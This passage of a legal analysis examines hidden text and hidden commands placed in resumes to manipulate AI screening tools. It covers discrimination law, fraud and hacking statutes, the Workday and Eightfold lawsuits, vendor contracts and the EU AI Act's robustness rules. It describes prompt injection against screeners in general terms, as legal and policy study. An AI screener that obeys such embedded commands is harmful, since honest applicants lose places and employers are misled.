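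An employer would also argue that the applicants caused the disparity by their own choices. *Wards Cove* gives this argument some support, since it was meant to protect employers from liability for innocent causes outside their control. But Duke Power hadn't caused the difference in schooling between Black and white men in North Carolina. It was liable because it chose a requirement that turned that difference into a difference in jobs. A plaintiff could say the same about an employer that chose a screener which turns hidden text into interviews. The comparison isn't perfect, because people can't easily change their schooling but anyone can paste in a line of white text. A court might be reluctant to find discrimination against applicants who lost out because they declined to cheat, though their honesty would be an odd reason to deny them a remedy.

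This argument is strongest at the third step. Software that reads only the text a person can see would remove the advantage of hidden text and cost little. If hidden text caused the gap, this alternative would also shrink it, as the statute requires. But an employer that has never heard of the alternative hasn't obviously refused it, so it would matter whether a vendor, an auditor or the plaintiff had proposed it.

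### If a detector wrongly flags one group

An employer that screens for hidden text can create a different disparity if its detector wrongly flags one group more often than others. Causation is easier to prove in this case because the employer's decision leads to the harm without any applicant's dishonesty contributing to it.

The numbers are much less favourable to the plaintiff. At the error rate in the hireEZ comparison, a detector would wrongly flag about 180 people in 100,000. Suppose that 150 of them came from one group of 50,000 and 30 from another, and that the employer rejected all of them automatically. The detector would have wrongly removed 0.3% of one group and 0.06% of the other, but

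impact ratio = (1 − 0.003) ÷ (1 − 0.0006) ≈ 0.998

Wrongful flags alone would push the ratio of selection rates below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 only if the detector removed more than a fifth of one group. Below that level, a detector could wrongly flag one group five times as often as another and still pass.

The split would not look like chance, though, because 150 to 30 is about nine standard deviations from even. A plaintiff would argue that this makes it significant whatever the ratio, and the employer would reply that 120 extra rejections among 50,000 people have no practical significance. The Guidelines require both statistical and practical significance, so the employer probably has the stronger argument, at least under the Guidelines.

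Keeping out applicants who deceive the employer is a legitimate purpose, so the employer would defend the detector on that ground. Automatically rejecting flagged applicants is harder to defend, because having a person review each flag is an obvious alternative and costs little per applicant.

Disabled applicants may have a more direct claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability unless the employer can justify them. A blind applicant rejected because a detector wrongly flagged an image description as a hidden instruction might therefore not need group statistics. No ruling appears to have applied this rule to a hidden-text detector.

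### If the screener is too easy to fool

A plaintiff might also cite the screener's vulnerability to hidden text to attack the employer's defence. If a screener selects fewer women for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as how it counts years of experience, the employer must show that the scores are job related. The plaintiff could reply that a score that rises when a resume contains the right hidden command measures something other than fitness for the job.

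This works only after the plaintiff has shown a disparate impact. A screener that anyone can trick and that is equally bad for every group may waste money, but it doesn't violate Title VII. Fixing the weakness wouldn't satisfy the third step, because counting years of experience would still disadvantage women.

The strength of the argument depends on what the employer has to prove. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of validation evidence. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict job performance, content evidence shows that the test represents important parts of the job, and construct evidence shows that it measures a trait the job requires. An employer might say that its screener compares the skills in a resume with those in the advert. That sounds like content evidence, but the description is false for an applicant whose score came from a hidden instruction.

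At current rates, manipulation would hardly change the overall statistics. Suppose that honest applicants' scores have a correlation of ρ with later performance. A share *p* of applicants, no better or worse than the others, use hidden text to get a score *c* standard deviations above the average. The correlation for everybody becomes

(1 − *p*)ρ ÷ √(1 − *p* + *pc*² − *p*²*c*²)

If ρ is 0.30, *p* is 1% and *c* is 2.5, the correlation falls only to 0.29, which an employer could comfortably report. But manipulation could have a much larger effect on who is selected. In the most selective example above, hidden instructions accounted for four of the ten places. A plaintiff would therefore want to examine the top of the ranking, since the employer selects people from there.

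The plaintiff would probably have a stronger argument in the fact that different models judge the same ordinary, unaltered profiles differently. An employer can't rely on a validation study of another model, and a study of its own screener may be out of date once the vendor replaces the model.

The Office of Legal Counsel would set a much lower standard. It argues that a practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and that tests and similar requirements, such as background checks, SAT scores and aptitude tests, are presumptively job related. AI screeners aren't among its examples, but an employer would argue that they belong there. Under this standard, a screener that usually gives sensible results would pass despite an occasional failure. A presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to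 demonstrate job-relatedness.

The Office would also require the plaintiff to prove that an alternative is equally effective, counting cost and other burdens, and would resolve reasonable doubts in the employer's favour. Reading only visible text might meet even this standard, but training a model to resist hidden instructions might not, because the employer could say that the stricter model was losing good applicants.

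An employer's attempt to correct a disparity can also be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would be liable if it kept the results. An employer that raised one group's scores to offset another group's hidden text would face the same problem. Ignoring hidden text in every resume is much safer, since the employer would have good reason to do it even if the groups' rates were identical.

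### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

Britain and the European Union call this indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, it occurs when an employer applies the same provision, criterion or practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives use a similar definition and require the means to be appropriate and necessary. Neither sets a four-fifths threshold. Employers also have to do more to rule out alternatives, because a practice is hard to justify as proportionate or necessary if a milder one would work as well. In the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that a better alternative exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had lower pass rates on a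 test, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain why. That would help an applicant challenging an opaque screener, but the applicant would still need evidence of the disadvantage, and there is none yet for hidden text.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American discrimination law as written now differs greatly from what the federal government enforces. In May 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency responsible for Title VII, published advice on applying disparate impact and the four-fifths rule to hiring algorithms. It removed the advice from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*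 quotes the order's claim that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that an internal EEOC memo directed staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel in February 2026 whether the agency's approach was constitutional. The Office replied on June 9 that it was not. It reasons that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to protect themselves. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On that reading, the three arguments about hidden text would probably fail, because the fact that applicants can manipulate a screener is poor evidence that anyone meant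 to discriminate.

The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court ruled for the workers despite a finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination there was serious, noting that the company had segregated its jobs by race. It also relies on recent Supreme Court decisions about voting and housing that limit liability based on statistics. Those decisions give the argument some force, but they interpret other statutes.

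Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, from a law firm that advises employers, says it binds only the EEOC. Both agree it isn't a court ruling. Other agencies have acted on it or reached similar positions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department made a similar retreat for schools in July, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, followed in August.

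The EEOC has withdrawn some guidance and proposed to end other requirements. On June 29, it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* connects that vote to an enforcement plan that focuses more on race- and sex-conscious practices, including diversity programmes. On October 28, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

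The agency also wants to stop collecting demographic reports from employers. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 in July to propose this. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report how many workers they have by sex, race and type of job. The EEOC (2026) took public comments until August 24. Ending the reports would make it harder to spot companies with unusual workforces. It would matter less in a case about a screener, because calculating a selection rate requires data on applicants and the reports cover only employees.

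The Uniform Guidelines appear to still be in force, but the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of them. According to Ogletree Deakins, another employers' law firm, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. Even if the EEOC kept to its timetable, the Guidelines would remain in effect through December. According to the agenda, the rescission won't change how other agencies interpret them.

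A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, including the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This could matter more to anyone challenging a screener than losing the four-fifths rule, because a statistician can calculate selection rates without the Guidelines but still needs to know who applied.

### What private plaintiffs can still bring

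Applicants can still sue. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion neither changes Title VII nor ends private disparate-impact cases. Only Congress can repeal the 1991 test, although the Supreme Court could narrow it or strike it down. Courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind them, just as the Guidelines did not.

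An applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. The agency can then close the charge and issue a notice that allows the applicant to go to court. If it does, the applicant loses an investigator who can demand records, a serious loss when the evidence is inside an employer's screening system. A court can order the employer to change its practices, provide back pay or hire the applicant, but Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Because the remedies are limited, a lawyer might reasonably decline to represent one rejected applicant but agree to represent thousands.

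Applicants may also have claims under laws other than Title VII. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law in 2005, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that law out of its opinion. Courts have disagreed about whether job applicants, as well as employees, can bring these claims, a question that matters in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about screening software. Disabled applicants have the claim described above, and state laws add others.

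Rescinding the Guidelines would not necessarily help employers. Ogletree Deakins points out that the Guidelines gave companies an accepted way to prove that a selection procedure was job related, and that rescission removes this method but leaves the liability. Courts may keep using the same principles because they rest on decades of research and precedent. The firm advises employers to keep their validation records and warns that destroying evidence needed for a lawsuit can itself be penalized.

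For an AI screener, the useful records would include the original resumes, the text the software extracted, the model version, and the scores. Without them, applicants and employers would both struggle to show whether hidden text caused a disparity.

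## Who is liable when a hidden instruction works, or when a flag is wrong?

No court appears to have ruled on a hidden instruction in a resume, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about lies on job applications, computer-crime statutes, and a few lawsuits against companies that sell screening software. Even so, an American employer can clearly reject or fire someone who hid text in nearly all cases, and an honest applicant who lost a place because of the hidden text can almost never sue. It is much less clear what a vendor owes applicants.

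### What the applicant can lose

Most American employees work "at will", so either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An employer that finds hidden text can withdraw an offer or dismiss the person without proving that the text was false or that it worked. British employers have less freedom once an applicant has accepted an unconditional offer, because that creates a contract. But damages for breaking it rarely exceed pay for the notice period, and most employees can't claim unfair dismissal until they have worked for the employer for two years (Parliament has voted to cut this to six months).

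The content of the hidden text matters more if the employer wants compensation. A misrepresentation claim requires a false statement of fact that led the employer to act. Carl made a false statement by claiming, in hidden text, a master's degree he never earned. Ben's hidden list of tools was true, and Ana's hidden command to recommend her wasn't a statement of fact. An employer could argue that Ana implied the visible page was her whole application, but that is a weak basis for a lawsuit.

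Even Carl could argue in his defence that nobody at the company read his claim. The employer would reply that it relied on a score the claim had raised. The employer's argument seems stronger, because otherwise applicants could lie freely to any company that automated its screening, but a court would still have to accept it.

An employer can also discover hidden text during a lawsuit about something else. Christine McKennon sued the Nashville Banner for age discrimination after it dismissed her at 62. When the company's lawyers questioned her, they learned that she had copied confidential documents, and the company said it would have fired her for that alone. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this "after-acquired evidence" didn't defeat her claim but did limit what she could recover. An employee in that position generally can't get the job back or receive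 future pay, and back pay normally stops on the day the employer found out. Lower courts have applied the rule to lies on job applications.

Suppose that a company dismisses Ana because of her age, finds the hidden command eight months later, and loses at trial after two years. If she earned $6,000 a month, then

back pay without the discovery = 24 × $6,000 = $144,000

back pay with the discovery = 8 × $6,000 = $48,000

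The company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the command. That could be hard without a written rule, since managers disagree about how serious the trick is.

### When hidden text could be fraud

People have gone to prison in Britain for lying on a CV. Jon Andrewes became chief executive of a hospice in Somerset in 2004 after inventing degrees and exaggerating his experience, and later chaired two NHS bodies. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year sentence. In *R v Andrewes* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that confiscating all of the roughly £644,000 he had earned after tax would be disproportionate, because he had done the work. The state could take the difference between what he earned and what he would have earned without lying. That difference was more than the £96,737 he had available, so he had to pay the full available amount.

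Andrewes lied to people, but the Fraud Act 2006 also covers a lie that only a machine receives, because a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds "with or without human intervention". The lie doesn't have to work, so Carl's hidden degree could be a crime even if a parser dropped it, provided he acted dishonestly and meant to gain a salary. The Act fits Ana's case badly because she asserted no fact, and it doesn't fit Ben's at all unless his list was misleading.

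American federal law has no general offence of lying to a private employer. The wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property through important lies sent electronically. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about a painting contractor, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove the defendant meant to cause a financial loss. This makes it easier to charge someone who lied to get a job and then earned the salary, though prosecutors rarely have a reason to charge someone over an ordinary resume. Lying on an application for a federal job is a separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison.

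### Do hacking laws reach a file the employer asked for?

The main American statute on computer break-ins is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One part of it prohibits getting information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that misusing information he was entitled to look up didn't violate that part. The case against Ana under that part is even weaker, since she used the employer's own upload form and took no information, although security researchers call her command an attack.

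Another part prohibits sending "a program, information, code, or command" that intentionally causes damage without authorization. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so a prosecutor could argue that a manipulated score impairs the integrity of the employer's data. The wording allows this argument, but it is not very persuasive, because the screener still works, the employer's files are intact, and a visible exaggeration could have produced the same score. In *Van Buren*, the Court described the damage the statute covers as technological harm, such as corrupted files. An employer suing under the Act would generally need to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

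British prosecutors have a slightly better argument. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised acts meant to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, and an inflated score is arguably unreliable data. An employer's invitation to apply doesn't authorise everything an applicant puts in the file. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer, and the defence argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent didn't extend to messages meant to disrupt the system. But one line in a resume is very different from five million emails, and the comparison is even weaker for hidden qualifications, which give no command.

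### What the employer owes to applicants and the public

An employer remains responsible for discrimination in its hiring even when a vendor's software screens the applicants. Apart from discrimination, a private American employer generally has no duty to choose the best applicant or use an accurate screener, so an applicant passed over for someone who used hidden text has no claim against the employer for that alone. Public employers are more exposed to legal challenges because civil-service rules often require them to select on merit.

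The honest applicant might consider suing the person who hid the text. American courts recognise a claim for wrongful interference with somebody's business prospects, and two California Supreme Court decisions show its limits. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a sales agent would have earned a commission of more than $30 million if its client had won a military contract from South Korea. A rival won, allegedly with bribes and sexual favours, and the court let the agent sue. In *Roy Allan v. American Asphalt* (2017), companies that had lost bids for public roadwork said the winner had bid low by underpaying its workers. The court rejected their claim because they had no existing relationship with the public agencies and only a hope of getting the work.

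A job applicant is usually more like the losing bidders. The claim also requires conduct that was unlawful in some other way, and that would be easier to show against Carl than against Ana.

People injured by a bad hire have a better-established claim. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the owners of a Minnesota apartment complex hired a caretaker without properly checking his past, which included violent crimes, and gave him a passkey. He used it to enter a tenant's home and rape her. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owners for negligent hiring, and held that employers must take reasonable care when hiring for jobs that could put the public at risk.

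Hidden text adds little to this kind of case. The employer is at fault for not checking the person before hiring them, and a high score from a screener is a poor excuse for skipping that check, whether or not anyone manipulated the result. The doctrine also matters far more for a caretaker or a nurse than for a data analyst.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on vendor liability is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and gotten none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the work he was already doing there as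 a contractor.

Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Law and the Workplace (2024), an employment-law blog, reports that the court dismissed his first complaint because it didn't show that Workday was an employment agency, and that he then added the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that when Workday tried to end the case, the EEOC backed Mobley in a brief that relied on guidance the EEOC later deleted.

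Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim that Workday was liable as its customers' agent proceed. She reasoned that the customers had allegedly handed over a traditional part of an employer's job, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and that it made no difference whether a person or a program did it. At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable in that scenario.

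Lin also dismissed the employment-agency claim for good because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because he had no facts to support it. She wrote that many software companies are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet has not taken part in the decision.

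A judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that Workday discriminated. Mobley's record of rejections was a reason to let the case continue, but it is weaker as proof. If a qualified person had a 5% chance of getting through at each employer, and the applications were independent, the probability of failing 100 times would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

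If each application had a 2% chance of success, the chance of Mobley being rejected every time would be about 13%. Workday's customers have so many applicants that some qualified people will have a record like his by chance.

In May 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed the case to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt in to, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that some members weren't qualified for the jobs they had wanted. Lin replied that the alleged injury was having to compete on an unequal footing, which a person can suffer whatever their qualifications, although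 qualifications might affect who gets damages. An honest applicant competing against people who use hidden text is also on an unequal footing, but that alone doesn't bring the applicant under discrimination law.

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that they can't (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed people outside California to bring claims under California law because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California law makes the vendor liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment,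 according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses which features to use. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

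That is a serious gap in an age case. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This point is weaker than it sounds, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A better comparison would use success rates for similar applicants and jobs. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

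*Mobley* does not make a vendor liable merely because its screener is easy to fool. But if manipulation harmed a protected group, an applicant might be able to sue the vendor as well as the employer. The same could apply if a detector harmed a protected group. When a language model judges which applicants look dishonest and the employer rejects them without checking, the vendor plays a much larger part in the decision than a spreadsheet maker would. Britain's Equality Act also makes agents liable for their own discrimination, but no reported British case appears to apply this to screening software.

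### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a report

A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which doesn't require proof of discrimination. The Act regulates companies that supply reports on people to lenders, landlords and employers. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. The reporting company must take reasonable steps to make the report accurate and must investigate if the applicant disputes it.

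Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) in a California state court, and the case later moved to federal court. They allege that Eightfold gathered data on applicants from sources including social media and sold rankings to large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that applicants had no chance to correct mistakes. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes another allegation, that the software labelled people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide.

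The dispute is mainly about whether a match score is a "consumer report". MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' information for an employer's internal use. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, agrees that courts shouldn't stretch an old statute to cover new software. In the plaintiffs' favour, the Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people for others. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

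The answer may depend on where the data came from. A score based on outside information looks much like a background check, while one based only on the submitted resume looks more like the employer's own software. Most screeners and hidden-text detectors are closer to the second kind, so a win for the plaintiffs against Eightfold might not help an applicant whom a detector had wrongly flagged.

If the Act did apply, damages could be $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, according to National Law Review, or $10 million to $100 million for 100,000 applicants. But the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company doesn't willfully violate the Act if it followed a reasonable reading of the Act, even a mistaken one. Vendors would therefore have a strong defence until a court rules that their scores are reports.

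### Where the model's developer stands

Many vendors build their screeners on a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. No court appears to have held a model's developer liable for a customer's hiring decisions. Lin's spreadsheet comparison gives developers a good argument, because they sell a general tool, the vendor writes the prompt, and no employer has asked the developer to choose anybody. But a spreadsheet applies the rule somebody typed into it, while a model evaluates the candidate, so a plaintiff might argue that the vendor had passed the employer's job on to the developer. That case would be harder to make than the one against Workday, since the developer may not know that its model is screening resumes.

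Developers also protect themselves through their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. A vendor that rejects applicants without that review would be breaking the terms and would find it hard to blame OpenAI. It also could not easily claim it believed the model was immune to hidden instructions, because developers publish how often their models fail tests against them.

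Product liability law is unlikely to help an applicant who loses out on a job, because it mostly compensates people for injury and damaged property. The EU's new rules, which apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and also cover destroyed data, but they don't cover the loss of a job either.

### How contracts divide the loss

The contract between an employer and a vendor determines which of them bears a loss, but it doesn't limit what an applicant can claim from either. A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, usually from lawsuits by third parties. Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at one year's fees, and exclude indirect losses.

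Suppose an employer pays $100,000 a year for a screener and settles a discrimination claim for $600,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor and must pay at least $500,000 itself. If the contract includes an indemnity for discrimination claims and exempts it from the cap, the vendor might pay the whole settlement.

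An American employer without such a clause may recover nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers* (1981) that Title VII gives an employer no right to make others who took part in the discrimination share the cost. Even a clause may fail. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010), a federal appeals court wouldn't let the owner of apartment buildings make its architect pay the whole cost of violating housing and disability laws, because that would weaken the owner's reason to obey them. The case wasn't about employment, but a vendor would cite it.

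Ordinary warranties barely address manipulation. The vendor typically promises that the software will work substantially as its documentation describes, so an employer whose screener followed a hidden instruction would have to point to a statement in the documentation that this contradicted. More useful promises would be that the software scores only visible text and that the vendor will repeat the injection tests whenever it changes the model. Vendors would be right to refuse to promise that no hidden instruction will ever work, because no defence has achieved that with every real model. They might also ask for conditions in return, such as that the indemnity applies only if a person reviews each rejection.

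### Three applicants for one job

Suppose an American warehouse company is hiring a safety manager and interviews the top 30 applicants. Dana has no safety experience but ranks 30th because she hid a command in her resume. This pushes Eli, who is qualified, from 30th to 31st. A detector wrongly flags Fay because of leftover text in her resume template, and the company rejects her automatically.

The company can drop Dana once it finds the command, and an interview ought to expose her inexperience even if it doesn't. If it hires her and a visiting driver is injured because she runs the loading bay badly, the driver could sue the company for negligent hiring as well as for Dana's mistakes on the job. (The company's own workers would usually have to rely on workers' compensation.) The driver's lawyer might never mention the hidden text, since a call to Dana's last employer would have revealed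 her inexperience. The company could try to recover some of the money from the vendor, which would point to the liability cap and argue that it had only supplied a shortlist. The developer is even less directly involved in the hire than the vendor. If Dana had also hidden a false safety certificate, the company could sue her for deceit, though she probably couldn't pay much.

Eli has lost something, but not a great deal in money. If all 30 candidates had an equal chance of a job paying $90,000, a place on the shortlist was worth

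$90,000 ÷ 30 = $3,000

of the first year's pay. An English court compensated somebody for a similar loss in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). Eva Chaplin was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 acting jobs, and the organiser told her about the interview too late. She got £100 for the lost chance. But she had a contract with the organiser, and Eli has no contract with the company, the vendor or Dana. Unless he can connect his place in the ranking to a protected characteristic, he almost certainly has no claim, and he is unlikely to find out what Dana did.

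Fay's legal options depend on why the detector flagged her and who saw the result. If the hidden text was an image description that she needed because of a disability, she could sue under disability law. If the vendor passed the flag to other employers, she might have a defamation claim, although the law generally protects honest mistakes shared between people with a common interest in the information. Otherwise, her best hope is that courts treat the flag as a consumer report, which would entitle her to see and dispute it.

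*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) dealt with a similar mistake. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen their alerts. Fay's flag did reach the warehouse company, so she would be in the group that could sue. But she would first have to learn about the flag, and she wouldn't learn about it from an ordinary rejection email.

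## What do regulators require, and do the rules cover manipulation by applicants?

Fay can't challenge a flag she doesn't know about. Several newer laws require employers to tell applicants that software is evaluating them, and some also require tests for bias. None of the main rules mentions hidden text in a resume. The European Union's AI Act comes closest by requiring recruitment software to withstand manipulation, but that requirement doesn't apply until December 2027.

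The table shows the position on December 5, 2026.

| Rule | When it applies | Must the tool resist manipulated input? | Must anyone test for bias? | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From December 2, 2027 | Yes | Yes, mainly the vendor | Notice, human oversight, an explanation |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Now | Only under general duties of security and accuracy | Not specifically | Information, and human review of fully automated decisions |
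| UK data protection law | Now, as amended | Only under general duties | Not specifically | Much the same as in the EU |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Now | No | Yes, every year | Notice |
| California employment regulations | Now | No | No, but testing counts as evidence | No new right to notice |
| California privacy regulations | From January 1, 2027 | Not expressly | Not specifically | Notice, an explanation, and sometimes an opt-out or appeal |
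| Illinois HB 3773 | Now | No | No | Notice |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | From January 1, 2027 | No | No | Notice and human review |

### Which recruitment tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Most fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. For an AI screener, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the employer.

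Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. An employer can't avoid the rules just by having a recruiter approve the shortlist. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool that materially influences a decision may be high-risk even if a human makes that decision.

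An employer that pastes resumes into a general chatbot could have more duties than one that buys a screening tool, because under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider.

A hidden-text detector might be high-risk too, since it also analyses and filters applications. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and this exemption could cover software that removes invisible text from every file. It is much less likely to cover a detector that assesses whether an applicant meant to deceive and whose flags lead to rejections.

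### What Article 15 requires

The Act's rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must also deal with "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

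Ana's hidden command fits both phrases. She is authorised to submit a resume, but not to change how the screener scores it. A vendor could argue that an invited applicant isn't an unauthorised third party, but then the rule wouldn't protect a screener from the people with the most reason to manipulate it.

The Act covers hidden qualifications less clearly than hidden instructions, even though most hidden text in real resumes lists qualifications. Carl's invented degree is meant to cause a mistake, but so is the same lie in visible text, and the Act can hardly require software to detect every false claim. The better argument for covering his case is that he exploited a weakness in text extraction to show the screener something the recruiter couldn't see. Ben did the same, but his hidden list was true, so a vendor could say that the model made no mistake in crediting him.

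Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. That could cover accidents such as leftover template text or a resume that a parser has garbled.

The Act doesn't specify how much resistance to manipulation is enough. Security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a vendor whose screener followed one hidden command in twenty could call its measures appropriate, and a regulator would have no official figure to cite against that claim. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyzes these provisions and the difficulty of putting them into practice, and is meant to help the people writing standards and measurement methods.

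Those standards are unfinished. The main one on security is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment in May. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. A separate standard from ETSI (2026), another European standards body, names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but it covers AI systems generally and isn't specific to hiring.

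### Why the rules don't apply yet

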